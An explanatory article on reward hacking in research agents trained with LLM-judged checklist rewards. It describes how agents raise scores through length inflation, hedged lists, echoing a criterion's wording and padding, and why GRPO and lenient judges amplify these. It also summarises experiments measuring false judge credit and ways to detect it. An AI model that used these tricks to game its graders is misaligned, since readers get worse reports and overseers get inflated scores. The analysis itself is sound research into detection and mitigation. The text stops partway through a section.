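# Coverage hacking in research reports trained on checklist rewards

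## How checklist scores are used to train research agents

A deep research agent is a language model that searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer commercial agents, and academic groups have released smaller open models. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For long reports, the score often comes from a second language model, called the judge, which uses a checklist of weighted criteria specific to that question. Most papers call this checklist a rubric. Coverage hacking occurs when training raises the checklist score through changes that do not make the report a better answer.

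*Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic research agent with two tools. Search returns links and snippets, and Visit extracts the text of a page. The agent alternates between reasoning and tool calls, everything it retrieves stays in its context, and its last turn is the report. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes training on a mix of browsing tasks, some with known answers and others more open-ended, with checklists. A model that reasons step by step grades the responses.

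### One question and one checklist

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what older benchmarks test with a question about the properties of a semiconductor, whose only accepted answer is gallium nitride. A program can mark that answer by comparing two strings. This doesn't work for a question like why the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940 and what engineers changed afterwards. A good report could run to three paragraphs or thirty pages, and could start from the wind, the budget or the film of the deck twisting. Two good reports might not share a sentence, so a checklist replaces one large question about the report with several small ones.

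Here is an invented checklist, with the marks that a judge might give to one report.

| Criterion | Weight | Mark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that flutter, a twisting motion that draws energy from a steady wind, destroyed the deck | +5 | 1 | 5 |
| Explains that the narrow, flexible deck with solid side girders made the bridge vulnerable | +4 | 1 | 4 |
| States that engineers began to test suspension bridges in wind tunnels and to build stiffer decks | +3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
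| Gives the wind speed, about 40 miles an hour | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blames gusts that happened to match the bridge's natural frequency | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The report explains the flutter and the deck, mentions wind tunnels but not stiffer decks, and leaves out the wind speed. It avoids the old textbook error about gusts. The first four lines of the checklist are presence criteria, which a report meets by including something. The last is an absence criterion, which rewards leaving something out. In this case, a report loses points if it includes the error.

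The usual score is a weighted share:

score = (sum of weight × mark over all criteria) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

The positive weights add up to 14, so this report scores 10.5 ÷ 14, or 0.75. If it had also blamed the gusts, the judge would have marked the last criterion 1, and the score would have dropped to 6.5 ÷ 14, or 0.46. Negative weights reduce the top of the fraction but do not count in the bottom, so a bad enough report can score below zero. Sharma and colleagues use this formula, as do Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) in *DR Tulu*, an open research agent.

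Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a different formula. It gives a report credit for each negative criterion it avoids and divides by the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. Their judge answers only yes or no, and must answer no unless the report meets every part of a criterion. The bridge report would then lose its half mark for wind tunnels and score 13 ÷ 18, or 0.72. A blank page would score 4 ÷ 18 because it avoids the negative criterion about blaming gusts.

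The choice between the two formulas often matters little, because many training checklists contain no negative weights. *Dr.Credit* allows only weights of zero or more, and every weight in the data Mahmoud and colleagues used was positive.

### Who writes the criteria, and who marks them

Sharma and colleagues had people write their entire benchmark, which has 101 questions and 2,593 criteria. Each question has between 20 and 43 criteria, weighted from −5 to +5. Weights of 4 or 5 mark what a report must do, weights of −4 or −5 mark what it must not do, and smaller weights cover what is merely desirable. One person drafted each checklist, a second discussed it with the first, and a third reviewed the result. These "experts" had strong technical backgrounds and experience in designing tasks, but they were not specialists in each subject. The benchmark took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28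 hours per question.

In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a research agent on roughly 9,000 questions with checklists. Writing these by hand would have taken about a quarter of a million hours, so they used language models. They argue that a model shown only the question can miss important parts of a good answer or demand weakly supported ones, because a question rarely reveals what evidence exists. Their pipeline therefore starts with a topic, splits it into ever narrower sub-questions, retrieves documents for each, turns the narrowest ones into criteria, and finally writes the question that the whole set would answer. A second model checks the result. This ties the criteria to evidence, but only to the evidence that the pipeline retrieved.

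Checklists written by people don't necessarily give a better training signal either. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) compared research agents trained on several kinds of checklist. Agents trained with a checklist generator that had itself gone through reinforcement learning wrote better reports, as scored by one benchmark, than agents trained on GPT-5's checklists or on a general set of human-defined criteria. Because those human criteria were generic, the comparison is only weak evidence about criteria that took 28 hours to write for a single question. There is also evidence against having models elaborate on human-written criteria. When Sharma and colleagues had a language model expand their criteria with qualifiers and examples, agreement between judges and human markers fell by 15 to 22 points on a 100-point scale.

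Judges mark on different scales. Mahmoud and colleagues use yes or no, Shao and colleagues allow a half mark, the *DEEPRUBRIC* judge gives 0 to 4, and the one in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) gives 0 to 5. Finer scales give credit for partial work but are less reliable. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement between judges and people on finished research reports using macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages over the kinds of verdict. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 for yes-or-no marking and 0.53 to 0.57 with a middle grade. Some of that drop is to be expected, since three options leave more room to disagree than two.

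The score also depends on what information the judge receives. In *DR Tulu*, the judge receives the question, the report and a single criterion, but none of the cited pages, and is instructed to judge only the aspect that the criterion names. Developers usually add separate rewards to cover some of what the checklist leaves out. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, the checklist score makes up 50% of the training reward, correct format and citation quality 20% each, and use of the search tools 10%.

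Cost also affects the choice of judge, so the one used to train an agent is often not the best available. One *DR Tulu* run took 4,000 training steps, with 32 questions a step and eight reports a question, which is about a million reports to grade. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, without search, using a judge that cost a twentieth as much as the stronger model they kept for periodic checks. They say they used the cheaper judge because the stronger one was too expensive to grade every answer at every step.

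### How a score changes the agent

Most of these projects turn scores into training with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The agent writes a group of reports on the same question. The algorithm takes each report's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

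advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose four bridge reports score 0.75, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25, and ignore the other rewards, such as the one for format. The average is 0.50 and the standard deviation is about 0.20, so the best report has an advantage of about +1.2, the worst about −1.2, and the middle two 0. The algorithm then makes the text of the best report more probable and the text of the worst less probable. It limits how far a single update can go, and a further penalty discourages drift from the starting model.

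Every word the agent wrote in a report gets the same advantage. If the best bridge report also contains four pages on how the state financed the bridge, the update reinforces those pages along with the explanation of flutter. Over many groups this effect should average out, unless reports with such pages tend to score higher.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the gap between scores. If three reports score 0.75 and a fourth is identical except for a sentence giving the wind speed, which raises its score to 0.89, the fourth report's advantage is +1.5. It would still be +1.5 if the extra criterion had a weight of 5 or 0.1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, in general, when answers to a question barely differ in reward, the standard deviation is small and the advantages are large. So once an agent's reports are about equally good, training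 can reinforce an easy way to meet one minor criterion as strongly as a real improvement.

The agent usually doesn't see the checklist. In *DEEPRUBRIC* it writes from the question alone, and the models that Mahmoud and colleagues trained also worked only from the prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, the agent doesn't get the checklist either, but the environment reports the score at the end, with counts of how many criteria the report met fully, partly or not at all. The environment also provides hints written to avoid revealing the reference answer.

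Rewards carry information about what checklists tend to contain. If thousands of checklists include an item on limitations, reports with a limitations section will score higher on average, and the model will learn to add one even where nobody needs it. Yang and colleagues point to generic criteria such as "well-organized", which recur across their medical and science questions. A model can meet that criterion every time by opening with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the rest of the answer contains. This can happen without the model planning it or having any notion that a checklist exists.

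### What counts as coverage hacking

Coverage is the weighted share of the required content that the judge finds in a report. Some benchmarks measure little else. ResearchQA has 21,400 questions from 75 research fields, with checklists that draw partly on survey articles, and its score is the proportion of items that an answer satisfies, according to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Coverage hacking means raising coverage, or a checklist score of any kind, by changes that do not improve the answer. It takes four main forms, which often occur together:

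- Length inflation is growth of the whole report beyond what the question needs. The bridge report swells from three pages to twelve, and somewhere in the extra nine a sentence gives the wind speed.
- Hedged enumeration lists many candidate claims, with qualifiers, so that one of them matches the checklist: "The collapse may have involved flutter, resonance, weak cables, poor workmanship or some combination of these."
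- Echoing uses the words or topics that a criterion is likely to name without making the claim it asks for: "Aerodynamic forces and deck design played a crucial role."
- Padding adds material that is true but only loosely relevant, or repeats what the report has already told, as with a section on suspension bridges since the 1880s.

Echoing earns credit only if the judge is lenient. An accurate judge would give no credit for the sentence about aerodynamic forces, because it never mentions flutter. Length inflation can raise the score even when the judge makes no mistakes, because the report does contain the wind speed. More accurate judges can therefore fix only part of the problem.

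An agent is hacking the checklist when its score rises over training while the quality of its reports, as judged by someone independent of the training reward, stays flat or falls. Hacking can't be recognised from how a report looks. A longer report may answer more of the question, and an honest account of an unsettled dispute has to list the competing answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues make this comparison in two ways. First, they give the same answers and checklists to reference judges, which are stronger models that never supply the training reward. If the training judge gives credit that the reference judges do not, this suggests an error by the training judge. Second, they use checklist-free judging, in which strong models compare whole answers without seeing the checklist. If judges with the checklist rate the trained model higher and judges without it rate the untrained model higher,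 the checklist is the likely cause of the disagreement.

Yang and colleagues argue that a harsher stronger judge would not explain why one judge's curve falls while the other's rises, because a fixed bias would only shift a judge's whole curve up or down by a constant. This argument holds for a fixed bias, but not for a reference judge whose errors change as the model's style changes. Yang and colleagues concede this, so they also look at the criteria in dispute and at the answers themselves.

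Training experiments can show that a checklist reward causes these changes, but the best-controlled ones used medical and science answers written without search. Developers' accounts come from real research agents but rarely isolate a cause. Tests on finished reports can show whether extra text raises a score, but not whether training would lead an agent to add it. Trials of length penalties and altered checklists show which remedies help and what drawbacks they have.

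## Why the scoring formula pays for adding text

Suppose a writer wants only the highest expected checklist score and is deciding whether to add another claim to a decent report. The writer knows roughly what checklists usually contain but can't see the one for this question. Real agents need not reason like this, but training makes high-scoring text more probable, so this writer's choices show which habits the reward reinforces. The numbers below are illustrative unless attributed to a named source.

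### When one more claim pays

The new claim might meet a presence criterion that is still open, meaning that the report has not yet met it. Call the chance of that p and the criterion's weight w. The claim might also trigger an absence criterion that the report has so far respected. Call the chance of that q and the weight at stake v. The bottom of the scoring fraction depends only on the checklist, so extra text leaves it alone. The top changes by p·w − q·v on average, and the writer should add the claim whenever

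p·w > q·v

If both weights are 3, a claim with a 10% chance of meeting an open criterion and a 5% chance of triggering an absence criterion gains 0.30 points and loses 0.15 on average, so including it raises the expected score by 0.15.

q is the chance that the claim is false (or otherwise bad) in a way that some criterion covers and the judge notices, not just the chance that it is false. If a claim has a 40% chance of being false but the checklist covers only one such error in ten, q is at most 0.04. With no absence criteria, the right-hand side is zero, so any claim with some chance of matching a criterion is worth adding.

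The condition for adding a claim, p·w > q·v, does not include length. But every sentence takes a human reader's time, so a considerate writer would add a claim only if p·w exceeded q·v + c, where c accounts for that time. A length penalty is meant to add c to the formula, but it deters padding only if it is larger than what a typical extra claim adds to the score.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe the usual checklist reward as a measure of recall, the share of the wanted content that an answer contains. A library search that returns every book has perfect recall. The reward does not measure precision, which they define as the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct.

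Absence criteria could discourage adding text if they carried enough weight, but they carry little in the medical and science checklists that Mahmoud and colleagues used. The researchers had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 questions and found that presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. An answer that failed every absence criterion would lose only about 9 points in 100. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with checklists written by physicians, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the imbalance exists because it is much easier to list the facts and disclaimers an answer should include than all the ways it can mislead, ramble or get something subtly wrong.

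### Only the first error costs anything

Many absence criteria are broad yes-or-no items, such as "the report contains no factual errors". A report can fail such a criterion only once, so q is zero for every later error of the same kind, and the condition for adding a claim becomes p·w > 0.

Take a checklist of ten criteria with equal weights. Nine ask for facts, and the tenth asks for a report without errors.

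| Report | Facts present, of nine | Errors | "No errors" criterion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 5 | 0 | met | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60 |
| Padded | 8 | 1 | not met | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80 |
| Padded and careless | 8 | 6 | not met | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80 |

The padded report scores 0.20 higher than the concise one, and five further errors don't change its score. Padded reports would still score higher if the error had a negative weight instead. The formula would then divide by the sum of the nine positive weights, so the concise report would get 5 ÷ 9, or 0.56, and both padded reports would get 7 ÷ 9, or 0.78.

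Because the absence criterion can be lost only once, adding many doubtful claims can raise the expected score even when adding one would lower it. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of meeting a further criterion and a 10% chance of being an error that breaks the absence criterion, again with equal weights. The first claim lowers the expected score. But the chance that the absence criterion is still intact falls with every claim, to 48% after seven, so the eighth has an expected loss of 0.048 and an expected gain of 0.05. Seventeen of these claims together have an expected gain of 0.85 of a criterion and an expected loss of 0.83. To maximise the expected score, the writer should therefore add either none of them or a great many. A trained agent can differ from a perfect maximiser here, because an agent that changes a little at a time might never get past the first few claims.

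Deducting points separately for each error would keep q·v in the condition no matter how many errors the report already contained. A graded mark from 0 to 4 partly has this effect, but only until the mark reaches 0.

Short-answer benchmarks create a closely parallel incentive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, because admitting ignorance always earns zero while some guess always has a chance of credit. A short-answer question allows only one guess, but a report has room for several, which makes a hedged list attractive.

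### Easy criteria make up for hard ones

Under a weighted sum, points from one criterion can replace points from another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which studies clinical answers written without search, gives an example in which a reminder to stay hydrated can earn the same credit as a correct triage decision. The reminder is a stock sentence, but the triage decision takes clinical reasoning that the model doesn't reliably have.

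The expected score is the sum, over all criteria, of each criterion's share of the total weight times the probability of meeting it. Raising that probability by ten percentage points adds the same amount to the score for any two criteria of equal weight, even if one takes much more effort. A writer of limited skill therefore does best by concentrating on the easy criteria. The paper calls this "an argument about the objective, not a convergence proof", meaning that it identifies what the reward favours but does not show that training produces it.

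The argument does make a prediction that needs no training to check. The researchers took an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them, and recorded how the reward moved:

- Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points.
- Naming only the topic changed it by −0.4.
- Recommending a needless high-risk test changed it by +0.3.
- Deleting the key advice changed it by −0.9.

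A paraphrase that kept the meaning moved the reward by about one point, so only the 7.3-point gain from naming one more item is clearly larger than that. An answer that dropped its most important recommendation and named one more item would score higher than before. The near-zero result for topics shows that this reward did not rise for every kind of relevant-sounding text.

### A lenient judge makes every topic a chance

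Everything so far would hold with a judge that applied each criterion perfectly. Now suppose the judge sometimes credits a criterion because the report touches on its subject. If t is the chance that a passage really meets the criterion, and f the chance that the judge credits it when it does not, then

p = t + (1 − t)·f

An empty passage meets no criterion, but the judge still credits it with probability f. If a report meets ten of twenty equally weighted criteria, it can add a vague paragraph on each of the other ten. When the judge wrongly credits one in five of these, the score rises from 0.50 to 0.60, although the reader has learned nothing more. Training experiments have found that f varies widely between judges.

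False negatives by the judge also encourage length. A perfect judge gives no credit for repeating a fact, since the criterion is already met. But if the judge sometimes misses a fact in the middle of a long paragraph, repeating that fact in a summary gives it another chance to count.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, express a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

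judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise varies by chance from one answer to the next. Bias is credit consistently given for some feature of the text, such as confident wording, regardless of its value. An agent can learn to exploit bias because, unlike noise, it tends not to average out over thousands of reports. In these terms, hacking means that average bias rises during training while true quality does not.

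They are referring to the judge's own preferences, but an incomplete checklist has the same effect. If a careful reader would rate the padded report in the table at 0.50, then its score of 0.80 consists of 0.50 of quality and 0.30 of bias, even if the judge marked every criterion correctly. In practice, nobody observes true quality directly, so nobody can tell how much of a rise in score is quality and how much is bias.

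### GRPO magnifies small gaps

A padded report might score only slightly higher than the other reports in its group, but as the wind-speed example showed, the size of the margin hardly matters under GRPO. If three reports score 0.60 and a fourth scores 0.70, the fourth has an advantage of about 1.73, and it would have the same advantage with a score of 0.61.

When one report outscores a group of otherwise tied reports, the size of the gap cancels out. If the group has G reports and the gap is g, the top score is g(G − 1)/G above the average, and the standard deviation is g√(G − 1)/G. Dividing the first by the second gives √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for four reports and 2.65 for eight. These figures use the population form of the standard deviation. The sample form, which the bridge examples used, gives 1.5 for four reports, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that GRPO's estimates depend on this convention.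 Implementations also add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so a gap smaller than that constant would not get the full boost.

*MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) calls the effect low-variance amplification. It studies instructions with several constraints that a program can check, where the reward is the share of constraints met, as in a checklist with equal weights. It also describes the opposite case, in which all answers score the same and the model learns nothing from the group. A criterion that every report in a group meets therefore does not affect the comparison, however important it is. When a group has only two reports, the division preserves only which one scored higher, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes.

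The division also magnifies the judge's mistakes. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat a reward as true usefulness plus noise, and show that the division inflates the noise when answers differ little in usefulness. They trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model with and without the division, using a learned reward and no checklist. Removing the division raised the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, from 48.7% to 52.6%. It made little difference in mathematics, where the reward was either right or wrong. Removing the division is at best a partial remedy for coverage hacking, because a padded report that scores higher still has a positive advantage, though a smaller one.

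Standard GRPO also has a length bias. It averages each answer's update over that answer's own length, so a bad report of 4,000 words is penalised a quarter as much per word as an equally bad report of 1,000 words. Li and colleagues changed this step because it favours longer text. Some of the growth in report length during training may therefore come from the algorithm rather than the checklist.

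### Optimisation can raise quality and then lower it

The general pattern is older than checklist rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a reward model, a network that learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model optimises such a reward too far. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, then optimised the language model against the smaller models' scores.

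The gold score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted the curve

gold score = d × (α − β log d)

where d measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point (the square root of a quantity known as the KL divergence), and α and β are constants for a given set-up. With the natural logarithm, the curve peaks where d equals e raised to the power α/β − 1. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which puts the peak further out.

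Gao and colleagues think the main cause of the fall is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores, even when the extra text no longer helps. They report seeing very long answers in other experiments where people would have preferred short ones. Random error alone cannot explain the fall. If the reward were true quality plus ordinary independent noise, choosing answers with higher rewards would still raise true quality, though by less than the rise in reward would suggest.

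*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later found that the gain achievable from a learned reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, whichever is smaller. Ten times as many comparisons therefore add only a little, and pushing the model further than the data supports risks over-optimisation. Neither result gives numbers for checklists, which aren't learned from comparisons, but the shape of the curve is a reason to check whether quality peaks while the checklist score is still rising.

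### Whether training finds these strategies, and when more text helps

GRPO can reinforce a trick only after the agent happens to produce it, so rewarding a feature doesn't guarantee that it will spread. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a bonus of 0.5 for answers that showed one of four features: particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a set format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model, without search, on general instructions and on health questions. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations, between steps 68 and 478. It never did so for blessings in the general instructions or for the format in the health answers, although the bonus was the same. Features that correlated with good answers early in training tended to take hold sooner. That pattern rests on six runs of one small model, but if it holds more widely, length should be among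 the first features an agent discovers.

Longer answers are often better. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question scored higher with all six judges tested, at median rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74, because an answer that covered more of the criteria was both longer and better. The link disappeared across writers. One family of models wrote answers 2.3 times as long as another's, but the two families' scores averaged 0.868 and 0.875. The answers were a few hundred characters long and nobody was training on the scores, so the comparison shows only that extra length can be a by-product of useful content.

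The add-a-claim condition can't distinguish facts the reader needs from padding that happens to match a criterion, because both have a high p. In the ten-criterion example, the three extra facts could be exactly what the reader asked for and the error a misspelt name, in which case the longer report deserves to win. But it would also score 0.80 if the extra facts were trivia and the error were a wrong drug dose.

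## Training experiments: judges that credit words and topics in place of claims

A vague paragraph earns points only when the judge accepts a topic in place of a claim. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often judges do this, and how much a model gains from it in training, by training the same model several times with different judges and changing nothing else. The model wrote medical and science answers without search, so the answers cited no retrieved pages. They were limited to 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, which is much shorter than most research reports.

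### One model and two judges

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions. The checklists came from RubricHub, a collection that language models generated from reference answers. The model wrote sixteen answers to each question, and training ran for five passes over the data.

To choose the training judges, the researchers had several models mark the untrained model's answers to 1,000 questions in each field. They compared the verdicts with the majority vote of three reference judges: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They picked GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one.

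| Judge | Field | Agrees with reference judges | Wrongly gives credit | Wrongly refuses credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

These percentages are shares of all verdicts, so they understate f, the chance that a judge credits a criterion the answer does not meet. According to the reference judges, the untrained model earned about 25% of the available points in medicine and 30% in science. If it failed about seven criteria in ten, f was roughly 15% in medicine and 28% in science for the weak judge, and 7% to 8% for the strong one. Another cheap judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which the researchers tested but did not use, did far worse, wrongly giving credit in 37.1% of its medical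 verdicts.

The reference judges are language models too, so the researchers also compared all five judges with medical and science experts, on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. Each reference judge reached a macro F1 of 0.79 to 0.81. The strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, matched them with 0.80 in both fields. The weak one, GPT-4o-mini, reached 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science, only four to six points behind the reference judges on a 100-point scale. The experts marked answers by older GPT-4 models to different checklists, so this comparison tests the judges' general ability, not their accuracy on the trained models' answers.

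### How much of the new credit was false

The researchers saved a copy of the model every 25 training steps and had each copy answer the same 300 test questions. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training judge credits it now and did not credit it 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that looks false:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject) ÷ (weight of all newly credited criteria)

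Suppose the training judge newly credits three criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. All three reference judges reject the one with weight 3, and two of them reject the one with weight 2. The exploitation rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 0.30, because a criterion counts as falsely credited only if all three reference judges reject it. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore treat the rate as a lower bound. That is reasonable unless the reference judges share mistakes, in which case the true rate could be lower.

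With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

The starting level of 39% is not very informative about training, because a weak judge gives some false credit to any set of answers, and borderline criteria are especially likely to flip between credited and not credited from one checkpoint to the next. The rise is more informative, although a rate like this can rise either because false credit grows or because real improvement stops. The reference scores show that real improvement did stop. In the medical run with the weak judge, the score from the reference judges rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept climbing. In science, the reference score went from 0.30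 to 0.36 and then to 0.35.

Using a larger model did not prevent this. When the researchers repeated the medical run with the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the larger models earned higher reference scores. Each configuration was trained only once, so it is unknown how much the curves would vary by chance, but the weak judge produced the same pattern in two fields and at three model sizes.

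HealthBench provides a check with different questions and checklists and another judge, GPT-4.1. These are the scores of the two medical models on 1,000 of its conversations:

| Training step | Trained with the weak judge | Trained with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. (Mahmoud and colleagues report a 25% loss, but their scores give 19%.) Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with learned rewards, though the fall here is mild, and the final model still scored well above the untrained one. HealthBench's checklists also give most of their weight to presence criteria, so the benchmark can reveal a training judge's errors but is less likely to reveal a weakness that checklists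 share.

### What the judges got wrong

Across the four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that all three reference judges rejected. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and wrote one sentence on why the training judge had gone wrong, without mentioning the case's subject matter. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into types. The examples below are invented and use the bridge checklist or criteria like those in it.

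| Type of error | Share | What the criterion asks for | What the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing conjunct | 32.9% | Engineers began wind-tunnel tests and built stiffer decks | "Engineers began to test designs in wind tunnels." |
| Topical alignment | 21.1% | Flutter destroyed the deck | "Aerodynamic forces played a crucial role in the collapse." |
| Inferred content | 17.9% | The narrow deck made the bridge vulnerable | "Later bridges had much wider decks." |
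| Missing support | 16.6% | Solid side girders made the deck vulnerable, and why | "The solid side girders made the deck vulnerable." |
| Concept substitution | about 8% | Flutter destroyed the deck | "Resonance destroyed the deck." |
| Incomplete enumeration | about 3% | Three changes in bridge design | Two changes |

The judge's most common error was crediting a criterion when part of it was missing, even though the grading instructions require a "no" in that case. Marking the whole checklist in one call does not seem to explain the judge's errors, because agreement with the medical experts changed by less than 1.5 points when the researchers had judges mark one criterion at a time.

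Echoing exploits topical alignment most directly. The sentence about aerodynamic forces has the right vocabulary but makes no claim about what happened to the deck. Echoing can also exploit inferred content, because a suggestive phrase may lead the judge to infer a claim that the text doesn't make. Topical alignment and inferred content together make up 39% of the cases. Missing conjuncts and missing support instead reward text that states only the easy part of many criteria. Such text isn't echoing, because it makes real claims, but it still gets full credit for a partial answer.

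These shares describe the judges' errors, though, not the model's writing, and nobody counted how many of the credited passages were echoes. If the model had specialized in echoing, topical alignment should have made up a growing share of the errors, but the mix hardly changed during training. The model seems to have received more undeserved credit of every kind.

The mix of errors was also nearly the same for both judges, although the weak one gave about seven times as much false credit. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these errors come from the task of marking against a checklist rather than from the weaknesses of a particular model. That conclusion is weaker because both training judges come from OpenAI, as do the models that described and sorted the errors, which could make the results look more uniform than they are.

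### A warning signal that needs no reference judge

Running three expensive reference judges at every checkpoint costs a lot, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper sign that training has stopped helping. They put the checklist into the model's instructions, had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions, and calculated how probable the model finds those answers with and without the checklist in view:

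self-internalization gap = (average log-probability per token without the checklist) − (average log-probability per token with it)

The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the answers the model writes from the question alone become more like those it would write if it could see the checklist. Answers written with the checklist are a good target because they score much higher. The reference judges gave the untrained medical model 0.75 when it could see the checklist and 0.25 when it couldn't, and training never closed that difference.

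Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the reference score at 0.91 to 0.97. With the strong judge, the gap kept moving towards zero until the end of training, but with the weak judge it levelled off or reversed at about the time the reference score peaked. Nothing in the training judge's score at that point indicated that training should stop. A plausible explanation is that when the model can read the criteria, it doesn't write phrases that merely fool a weak judge.

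The gap can reveal only the judge's errors. If an agent learns to pad its reports with facts that the checklist actually asks for, its writing moves closer to what it would produce with the checklist in view, so the gap shows no sign of a problem.

### Why average accuracy is a poor guide to a judge

A judge's accuracy before training does not predict the outcome of training very well. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on HealthBench questions. They also trained the largest model on legal and financial questions from the PRBench benchmark. They selected twelve training judges and measured each one's agreement with three reference judges using F1, which combines the judge's rates of false credit and missed credit into a number between 0 and 1. All the answers were written without search.

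Training with very poor judges made models worse. The smallest model scored well below its untrained level after training with LFM2 24B, which had an F1 of 0.54 on the harder health questions. Among better judges, accuracy did not reliably predict the trained model's score. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76 on those questions. Training with Gemma produced one of the better 8-billion-parameter models, but training with Qwen3 8B, which was marking answers from a copy of itself, produced one that scored worse than the untrained model. On the mixed set of health questions, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the reference judges more closely than Grok 4.20 did, yet the model trained with it scored 0.37 and the one trained with Grok scored 0.46.

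One possible explanation is the difference between biased and random errors. A judge that errs at random can have the same F1 as one that consistently overrates some easy feature, but the model can exploit only the second. Undeserved credit also cancels out under GRPO if every answer in a group receives it. Plesner and colleagues did not identify which errors led to which results, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

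Their results don't contradict the exploitation rates, because they compared models' final scores, not the amount of false credit given during training. The model trained with Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge also ended up better than it started. Developers have a strong financial reason to keep using cheap judges. Marking 1,000 health answers cost an estimated $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, which marked one criterion per call and reasoned for longer. Averaged over all the tests, the model trained with Gemma scored only one point in 100 below the best available alternative. A developer who wants a cheap judge would therefore do better to try it in a short training run, with occasional checks by a stronger judge, than to rely on an agreement figure.

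### Adding a known bias to the judge

In the experiments so far, nobody knew in advance what the judge would overrate. Wang and colleagues built a test bed, CHERRL, in which they chose the bias themselves. In that experiment, described earlier, a small model learned to exploit a bonus in six of eight combinations of feature and question type.

CHERRL uses two copies of the same judge, Qwen3.5-27B. One copy marks the answer against its checklist and gives the clean score. The other only checks whether the answer has the chosen feature. The training reward is

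reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

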